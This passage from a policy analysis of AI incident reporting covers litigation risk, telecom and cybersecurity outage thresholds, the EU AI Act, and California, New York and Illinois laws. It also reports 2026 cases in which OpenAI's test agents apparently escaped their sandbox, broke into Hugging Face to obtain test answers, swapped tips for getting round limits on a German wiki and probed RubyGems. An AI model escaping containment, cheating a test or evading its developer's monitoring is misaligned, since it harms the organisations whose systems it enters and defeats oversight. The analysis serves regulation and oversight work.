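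A moderation flag records a message but not what happened to the person who sent it, and a complaint may go unread. Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm, alleges that the company didn't respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer (2026). If so, OpenAI held a record of a possible incident for months without anyone treating it as one.

Discovery depends on a document's relevance, not its title, so a record labeled a bug report can still end up in court. McGregor therefore recommends that companies have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Engineers could then fix a fault without anyone creating a damaging document. But this carries the risk, described by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, that engineers receive an instruction without the explanation behind it and other companies learn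 nothing.

### Whether reporting invites lawsuits

Two American policy specialists disagree about how much an incident database would add to these legal risks. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, replies that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements would have "documented evidence of due diligence".

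Recent cases partly support Thierer. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for allegedly misleading the public about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states support their claims about rogue agents with the company's own admissions about a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Plaintiffs can also use a company's internal safety research against it. In the Garcia case, Conway found it plausible that Google knew the app was defective, relying on allegations about Google employees' research into the dangers of its models.

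But not reporting incidents has not protected companies from lawsuits either. The Raines sued because of what they found on their son's devices, and most of the states' allegations concern matters other than the Hugging Face incident. A report might still have added to these lawsuits.

Jeanmarie's reply is strongest for negligence claims, where the issue is whether the company acted reasonably. It is weaker for strict liability, which can apply even to a careful company if its product is defective. Records of care may still help in those cases, for example by showing that a safer design was impractical or by defeating a claim for punitive damages. But if courts decide that chatbots are products, such records will help less as a defence than they would if chatbots were services. The new EU directive, by contrast, gives companies a reason to keep and disclose records, because a company that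 withholds relevant evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective.

Nobody has measured whether AI companies that report more incidents face more lawsuits. Hospitals offer some evidence in Jeanmarie's favour. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims against the University of Michigan's health system fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters after it began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. But claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too, and the hospitals were also paying patients, whereas reporting an incident to a government database involves no compensation. Carmakers and device manufacturers have also filed mandatory reports for years while defending product liability suits.

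Thierer favours a focused reporting system for critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. Jeanmarie would require reports of high-consequence events and leave reports of near misses voluntary. Her list of high-consequence events includes deaths, so it could cover a suicide like Adam Raine's, which Thierer's narrower test might exclude.

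## Failures treated as telecom or cybersecurity incidents

Phone and internet companies use AI to route traffic, allocate radio capacity, block spam and schedule repairs. When one of these systems fails, thousands of people can lose their connection even if nobody is injured and no personal data is leaked. The company may then have to report the failure under telecom law, cybersecurity law or both. Telecom regulators count lost service, measured in users and hours. Cybersecurity authorities mostly count intrusions and other attacks, although EU cybersecurity law now covers lost service as well. Neither count depends on whether AI was involved.

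### How regulators measure an outage

EU figures on telecom outages pass through two filters. Operators report significant incidents to a national authority, under thresholds that each country sets. The authority then passes on the largest to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which publishes an annual summary. *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting Under the EECC*, by ENISA officials Dekker and Vytogianni (2021), sets out the second filter. (The EECC is the EU's telecom code.) An incident belongs in the summary if it caused the loss of at least a million user hours (users affected multiplied by duration in hours). This test leaves out incidents that affect fewer than 25,000 connections or last less than an hour. An incident can also qualify by the share of the country's users it affects, such as more than 15% for over an hour or more than 1% for over eight hours. Smaller incidents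 may still qualify for other reasons, such as cutting off emergency calls, falling on an election day or appearing on the evening news.

In October 2024 the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, replaced the telecom code's reporting rules. As ENISA explains, an incident under NIS2 is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so an outage can count even if nobody broke into the system. If the incident has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a further report within a month.

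The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects outage reports in its Network Outage Reporting System, which it created after the September 11 attacks damaged phone networks in Lower Manhattan. Under the main threshold, an outage is reportable if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes. The FCC's example is a 30-minute outage that could affect 30,000 people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025), a company must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of determining that an outage is reportable, file an initial report within three days and file a final one within 30 days.

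The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential. According to its *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022), only government agencies with emergency duties may see them, and they may use them only for public safety, so a researcher studying AI failures would not qualify. In the EU, anyone can search ENISA's data online, but ENISA hides the country and the operator. The FCC's reporting threshold is only 15,000 user hours, so it learns of much smaller outages than ENISA does, but the public can't read about them individually.

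### How a long, mild failure escapes the count

Suppose a country has ten million mobile users, and one operator's AI system for managing capacity disrupts service for 300,000 of them. The table applies the numerical thresholds to three hypothetical versions of this failure.

| What happens | User hours lost | In ENISA's summary? | Reportable to the FCC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service at all for four hours | 1.2 million | Yes | Yes |
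| Ordinary calls fail for 50 minutes every evening for 90 days, but emergency calls work | 250,000 an evening, 22.5 million in total | Not if each evening counts separately | Yes, every evening |
| Internet speeds are 20% slower for 90 days | 648 million or none | Probably not | Probably not |

Measured in user hours, the slow internet service is by far the largest of the three failures, yet it is the least likely to be reported. Dekker and Vytogianni include degraded service, but their examples are severe: half of all calls dropping, half of internet bandwidth disappearing, or customers feeling that the service is no longer fit for purpose. The calculation also doesn't adjust for severity, so a 20% slowdown counts as either 648 million lost user hours or none, depending on whether regulators accept it as an outage. The FCC's user-minutes were designed for phone calls, so they probably wouldn't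 cover slow internet service either.

The failed calls fall below ENISA's thresholds for a different reason. Each evening's failure lasts less than an hour. An authority could reasonably treat the 90 identical failures as one incident, which would easily qualify. An American operator would have to report each evening's failure separately, since 300,000 users affected for 50 minutes comes to 15 million user-minutes.

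A failure can also affect too few people to meet ENISA's numerical tests. If the system gave 20,000 customers almost unusable service for a year, the failure would meet neither test, because 20,000 is below the minimum of 25,000 and is only 0.2% of the country's users. An AI system that treats one small group of customers worse than everyone else could easily stay below both limits.

### Where an AI error would be filed

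*Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), ENISA's latest telecom summary, covers 188 incidents, the most since the agency's records began in 2012. They caused a total of 1,743 million lost user hours. The hypothetical internet slowdown would have added more than a third to that total if regulators had counted it.

National authorities assign each incident to one of four root causes. In 2024 they recorded 113 system failures, 35 human errors, 25 natural phenomena and 15 malicious actions. They can also mark an incident as a third party's failure, and did so for 65 of these incidents. They can add more specific technical causes, such as a cable cut or a software bug.

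An AI error could fall under several of these headings, none of which identifies an AI model as the cause. Suppose a model wrongly reconfigures an operator's routers and cuts off service to a city. The authority might call this a system failure if the model acted alone, or a human error if an engineer had approved the change. It would be a malicious action if an attacker had fed the model false data. If a supplier had built the model, the authority might also mark the incident as a third party's failure.

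Faulty software changes would best describe the technical cause in this example, and authorities already divide incidents with that cause in this way. Such changes contributed to 29 incidents and led to the loss of 524 million user hours, more than any other technical cause. Authorities classed 13 of those incidents, which accounted for 341 million of the lost hours, as human error.

Faulty software changes also explain much of the apparent improvement since 2023, when Europeans lost 3,906 million user hours. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may have become more resilient. But the hours lost to faulty software changes fell by about 2,200 million, as much as the whole decline, so a few very large software failures in 2023 could account for the drop. The published figures don't show whether AI had any part in those failures.

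Only one of the 188 incidents was a near miss, whereas harmless events made up most of the reports in Wei and Heim's hospital example. The new NIS2 form has a separate option for near misses, but ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS v2 Manual*, a guide to the agency's reporting tool, indicates that choosing it removes the root-cause page. If an engineer stopped a model just before it took down a network, the report could therefore lack the root cause, the most useful fact about the event.

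There appears to be no publicly documented telecom outage caused by an AI system. Naydenov and colleagues discuss floods, arson, cable theft and software bugs, but not AI. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that AI has not caused outages, because an authority would probably have filed such an outage as a software fault or a human error.

The closest well-known case comes from cloud computing. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon Web Services tool had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access permissions. If a telecom operator gave the same explanation, ENISA's national partners would probably record the incident as human error.

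### India's six-hour rules

India has some of the shortest reporting deadlines. In April 2022, CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, issued directions that give companies six hours to report any of 20 listed types of cyber incident, compared with 72 hours under the GDPR. The Telecom Cyber Security Rules of 2024 also give telecom companies six hours. A first report written that quickly is likely to describe the symptoms of a failure and not its cause.

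*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examines whether telecom and cybersecurity rules would catch AI failures. Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications and Nene at a defence technology institute. They chose India partly because it has over a billion telecom subscribers but, like most countries, no general AI law.

They define a telecommunications AI incident as any event, circumstance or malfunction involving AI in a telecom network or service that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

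- (a) disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions;
- (b) unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse;
- (c) the introduction of "bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes" into automated processes;
- (d) harm to individuals, property or the environment.

The event may be malicious or accidental. This definition is much wider than the OECD's, because (a) includes mild degradation and (c) requires no harm. Almost every machine-learning model has some vulnerability, so an operator that applied (c) literally would be reporting constantly. The definition needs a severity threshold to be workable, and Agarwal and Nene leave the threshold to future regulation.

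The paper sorts 22 examples into three groups. Five are cybersecurity incidents, such as an attacker using deceptive inputs to evade an AI intrusion detector. Five concern data protection, such as a customer service chatbot disclosing private information. The other 12 are neither. For example, a model might reboot equipment at the busiest time of day, restore service to the wrong areas first after an outage, or give customers better or worse service depending on their brand of phone.

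The groups are not entirely distinct. In one of the 12, a maintenance system fails to detect a hardware fault and so causes an outage. A regulator that counts lost service could record this like any other outage. The cybersecurity group includes an AI firewall that blocks legitimate traffic, which could happen without an attacker.

### What Indian law covers and what it misses

CERT-In's 2013 founding rules define a "cyber incident" broadly enough to include harm to critical services through lost availability. Agarwal and Nene concede that a complete network outage caused by AI would fit. But the incidents companies must report under the rules are mostly attacks, such as probing a critical network or gaining unauthorised access to data. A model that gave one group of customers slower but working service would not qualify, and neither would one whose accuracy declined over several months.

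The final entry on the 2022 list covers attacks and "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting AI and machine-learning systems. An operator must therefore report it if a hacker corrupts its traffic model, but not if the model makes the same mistakes because its training data are out of date. An AI agent's intrusion into a company's systems would also fit the list, as unauthorised access.

The Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the government make cybersecurity rules for networks, but it doesn't define a reportable incident or mention AI. The 2024 telecom rules define a security incident as "an event having real or potential risk on telecom cyber security". These rules and a parallel set for critical infrastructure both have a six-hour reporting deadline. Agarwal and Nene conclude that both sets exclude failures unrelated to security. This reading is sound for bias and drift but less certain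 for outages, since most definitions of cybersecurity include keeping a service available.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers only breaches of personal data, so it would not apply to an AI system that merely caused congestion. Its detailed rules were still in draft when Agarwal and Nene wrote. The government issued the final rules in November 2025, and the breach duties take effect 18 months later.

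Agarwal and Nene identify four gaps in these laws. The telecom rules concentrate on cybersecurity, and the broader laws apply only to security violations and data breaches. None of the laws provides for the ways AI systems fail, and all are better suited to responding to individual incidents than to learning from many. Failures left uncovered include drift, biased service quality and spam filters that block legitimate messages.

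The study is a legal analysis of one country, and many of its incidents are plausible but undocumented. For example, it describes how the operator Bharti Airtel's spam filter could block legitimate messages, but does not describe a case in which it did. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that data on AI failures in Indian telecoms are scarce and attribute this to the lack of mandatory reporting. They are probably right in part, but without more data they can show which failures the law would miss, not how often those failures happen.

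India also has a source of records outside the three areas of law covered in the study. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) sets quality standards for dropped calls, delays and network availability. Since 2024 it has also required operators to report district-wide outages lasting four hours or more. These records could reveal some of the failures in the study, although a good regional average can hide poor service to a small group.

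### The eight recommendations

Agarwal and Nene would build AI incident reporting into existing telecom law instead of waiting for a general AI act. They make eight recommendations:

1. Extend the telecom rules to AI incidents, with mandatory reports of high-risk failures and voluntary reports from customers.
2. Put an existing body, such as TRAI or the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, in charge of collecting reports, running an anonymised database and penalising companies that don't comply.
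3. Require operators to grade their AI systems by risk and to reassess them regularly.
4. Reward reporting, for instance by protecting companies from liability for reports they make in good faith.
5. Protect personal data, trade secrets and the identity of whoever files a report.
6. Standardise the form and categories, including root cause, severity and the network functions affected.
7. Test AI functions for fairness, robustness and security when certifying telecom equipment.
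8. Cooperate with other countries through the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecom agency.

The study's sixth proposal would do most to make incident records useful, and India now has a technical standard for such records. The first proposal may not cover the failures that motivate the study, because it would make reporting mandatory only for high-risk incidents, and drift and slightly slower service rarely look high-risk at any given moment. Operators would also grade the risk themselves, and they would have a reason to grade it low because that would let them avoid mandatory reporting.

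The choice of authority is also disputed. Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, point out that India has no equivalent of CERT-In for AI incidents and propose an independent ombudsman for every sector. Agarwal and Nene prefer an existing telecom body because a new one would fragment oversight. They also warn that a government department could have conflicts of interest. That concern applies to one of their own candidates, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which is part of the Department of Telecommunications.

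### Whether existing outage duties are enough

Telecom operators must report large outages whatever the cause, which is a good argument that regulators don't need a separate AI category for them. In February 2024, AT&T's mobile network failed across the United States for at least 12 hours, blocking more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. The FCC investigated and published a report five months later, which traced the outage to a piece of equipment that AT&T had configured wrongly. If an AI system had made the same mistake, AT&T would have had the same duty to report the outage, and the FCC's investigators would have had the same chance to find the cause.

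Most outages don't lead to a public investigation, so the record of them depends on what the operator enters on a form. Regulators could fix much of this by adding a question about AI to their existing forms, which would be cheaper than creating a new duty. The question would need careful wording, because a single box marked "AI" could cause the same kind of confusion as the one on NCMEC's form. It could mix up models that caused an outage, models that attackers targeted and models that were only running at the time.

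Even with a better reporting form, failures below the reporting threshold would go unrecorded. The best remedy for those may not be specific to AI. If software slowed the internet in a poor district by 20%, customers would be equally affected whether the fault lay in a machine-learning model or a badly written conventional program. A rule that required operators to report persistently poor service, whatever the cause, would cover both. It would also produce many more reports, since small variations in quality are normal on any network.

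AI deserves separate attention mainly when many operators depend on the same system. Agarwal and Nene warn that a few vendors dominate the telecom equipment market, so a weakness in one AI product could cause failures in several countries. One operator's early report could warn the others, but only if it named the product and the authority shared that information.

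## Reporting duties written for AI

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, according to Wei and Heim. California joined them in January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Under the EU and American laws, a failure can be reportable even if it exposed no personal data, produced no illegal image and interrupted no phone service. But lawmakers mostly set the threshold for reporting at severe harm that has already happened. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of these intrusions did little measurable damage, so it was often unclear whether anyone had to report them.

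### The EU's "serious incident"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has one definition for both of its reporting duties. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
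- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes to safeguard fundamental rights;
- (d) serious damage to the environment or to property.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but sets a higher bar for most kinds of harm. It covers deaths that AI leads to "indirectly", such as when a doctor relies on software that misreads a scan and makes a fatal decision. Disruption, however, must be "irreversible" to count. If an AI error cut off a city's mobile network for four hours, it would be a major telecom outage, but the operator could argue that the disruption was reversible because service returned. The list also excludes near misses.

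Result (c) is the hardest to predict because it requires only a breach of a certain kind of law, such as data protection law, and no injury. The Grok images would arguably have met this part of the definition, although no content law obliged xAI to report them as a failure of its system.

### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The first reporting duty in Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and systems that act as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authority.

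The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that retrains a faulty model after an accident, for example, may destroy the only copy of the version that failed. None of the older reporting laws described so far protects the evidence so directly.

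Few companies will have to do any of this soon, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. From 2 December 2027, some deployers of these systems will have to assess how they affect fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Article 73 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will have little practical effect before then. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028.

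The Commission was due to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It released a draft that September, which appears to be the latest public version. According to Taylor Wessing, whether harm to property counts as serious under the draft depends partly on how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. The draft also makes result (c) much narrower than the Act's wording suggests. Only significant, large-scale infringements of fundamental rights would be reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

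Under the draft guidance, a hiring model that marks down older applicants could cause a serious incident without causing a personal data breach. But the provider would have to learn that the model was doing this on a large scale. A provider that never compares results by age would see only individual rejections.

Harm that builds up from many small events causes a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* gives the example of a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers split their work into innocuous-looking tasks for its model, Claude. The article argues that the attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because the harm came from the tasks together and not from any single event. Claude is a general-purpose model, however, so the Act's other duty fits such a case better.

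### Article 55 and the most powerful models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

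The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking it until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, but a company that hasn't is bound only by "without undue delay". News reports sometimes confuse the two documents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), for example, attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to Article 55.

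The Code's deadlines largely match those in Article 73:

| Result | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (most powerful models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No such category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

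The five-day category covers events such as cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Article 3(49) has no equivalent category, so the Code sets a deadline for reporting events that the Act does not expressly define as serious incidents.

The Code also calls for more information than most older laws do. A report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis. Unlike a GDPR breach notification, the report should show the authority which model failed and why. The company updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then files a final report within 60 days.

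Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's blog, that the Code mentions near misses in its rules on internal risk management. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its safety framework, but the commitment to report covers only serious incidents. A developer could therefore keep a long internal list of near misses and send the AI Office no reports.

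### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
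2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as the model helping someone make a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

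Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm. Its definition sensibly excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, because if every positive result were reportable, a company could avoid reports by testing less. Deception of the developer during a test of something else, such as the model's programming ability, is still potentially reportable.

The EU's definition covers many more ordinary harms than California's SB 53. If ChatGPT indirectly led to a suicide like Adam Raine's, the event could meet the definition in Article 3(49), and the Code's ten-day deadline would apply once OpenAI knew of the model's involvement. SB 53 would probably not cover it, because nobody stole the model's weights or, in any usual sense, lost control of the model. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring without hurting anyone, the incident could be reportable in California but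 fall outside the EU definition.

Under SB 53, a company must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to include a root cause. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office doesn't have to review their reports.

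The public can't obtain these reports, because the statute exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so even a detailed filing may become a single number in the summary.

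### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way as California's SB 53. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which will be 72 hours in both states instead of California's 15 days (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In New York, the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline doesn't require companies to report any failure that California's definition leaves out.

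The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It covered critical failures of technical controls and a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt and the model didn't have to deceive anyone. Lawmakers replaced this wording with California's when they amended the act to secure the governor's approval.

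SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used very similar language. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is likely but not certain, because the state and the company could have disagreed about whether the event increased the risk of a critical harm.

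### The agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena explain that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

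Two more cases became public in September, although both dated from the spring. In one, OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. They exchanged answers to test questions and tips for getting round the limits on their activity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story. In the other, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

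OpenAI notified the EU AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion but did not formally report the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so Soares (2026) goes further than the evidence in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* by saying that the AI Act required one.

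News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German website incident to the EU. On 7 September, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* cited the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, and AFP quoted him as telling reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report." Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident, citing its own earlier article. That article's headline used Regnier's remark that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box", which Reuters also quoted, so both versions may come from the same briefing. Regnier may have meant an informal report, or the earlier one about Hugging Face, but no public document settles the question because the AI Office doesn't publish the reports it receives.

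The website is also a hard case for the EU's definition. Hennis goes through the four results and finds that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account identifies an infringement of fundamental rights, and filling a dormant website with messages is far from serious harm to property. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* similarly finds that neither the Code's five-day nor its 15-day deadline clearly applied, because the agents stole nothing and did no demonstrated harm. Yet thousands of agents had spent about two months coordinating in public without permission, which a regulator of powerful AI would surely want to know.

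A reporting duty also doesn't help if the company doesn't notice the event. According to TNW, outside researchers found the activity on the German website after OpenAI's monitoring had missed it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership then knew about the incident for weeks before saying anything publicly. Because the Commission would not say when it received the report, outsiders can't judge whether it came "without undue delay".

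### Whether the AI Act required the Hugging Face report

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the AI Office about Hugging Face. OpenAI's notification doesn't settle this, because the Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company may prefer filing an unnecessary report to explaining later why it filed none.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article when they write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack. They reverse its conclusion about the intrusion, though their summary reflects the article's concern about future incidents.

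The doubt is reasonable because, as Fischer and Presta point out, the intrusion caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. Hugging Face did suffer some harm, and if the agents had exposed many people's personal data, that might have counted as an infringement of fundamental rights, result (c). But on the public facts, the incident does not clearly fit any of the four results.

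The best argument for a duty to report is that the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, and OpenAI had signed it. The Commission has also stated, in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Those guidelines are not binding. They explain how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but a court could decide that Article 3(49) covers only what it lists. A signatory would be unwise to rely on that reading, but a company that hasn't signed the Code would have more room to argue for it.

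Another objection is that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models from the Act until a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the German think tank cep, that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. OpenAI was running an internal test, and Article 55 concerns models that have reached the market. Küsters considers this gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

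Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes this exception but says nobody knows how it applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. An accidental escape fits this definition poorly, since OpenAI had not planned to gather data on Hugging Face's servers. One could reply that the exemption covers the test but not the unplanned intrusion that followed.

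The Commission told Soares that the duties for the most powerful models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), supports the opposing view because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the Commission by stating that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Courts can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to override a clear one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing.

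OpenAI's position is weaker if either model was already on the EU market. According to TNW, OpenAI attributed the intrusion chiefly to an internal research model that it never released. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if it was available in the EU by then, the exemption could hardly cover its role. Article 55 also imposes its duty on "providers" of these models, and OpenAI was already one. The article doesn't expressly limit the duty to incidents caused by a model on sale. No court has ruled on any of these points.

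### What the AI Office did next

The notification began a longer inquiry. In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. By late September it had sent AI companies its first formal requests for information. According to Soares, it asked how the companies secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta, citing that article, write that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient.

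In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Hugging Face intrusion had happened four months earlier, but the reports the AI Office had received evidently still didn't show how many incidents there had been. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported what seems to be its worst case but not the RubyGems incident.

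These requests may eventually produce better evidence than a stricter reporting rule would have, because a regulator can ask about what a company left out of its report. But the AI Office has to know enough about an incident to ask. It knew about RubyGems and the German website partly because unpaid outsiders had looked for traces of the agents and published what they found.

### Why California received no report

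At a hearing of the California legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Nobody had been injured, which ruled out the first and third kinds of incident, and there had been no mass-casualty event or billion-dollar loss, which ruled out the second. The incident could therefore have qualified only under the deception category.

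Arnold and Llerena examine each element of the deception category. In their view, the agents arguably used deceptive techniques against OpenAI by evading its restrictions and using stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a controlled setting, not to see whether agents would deceive it or attack a real company. The hardest element to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

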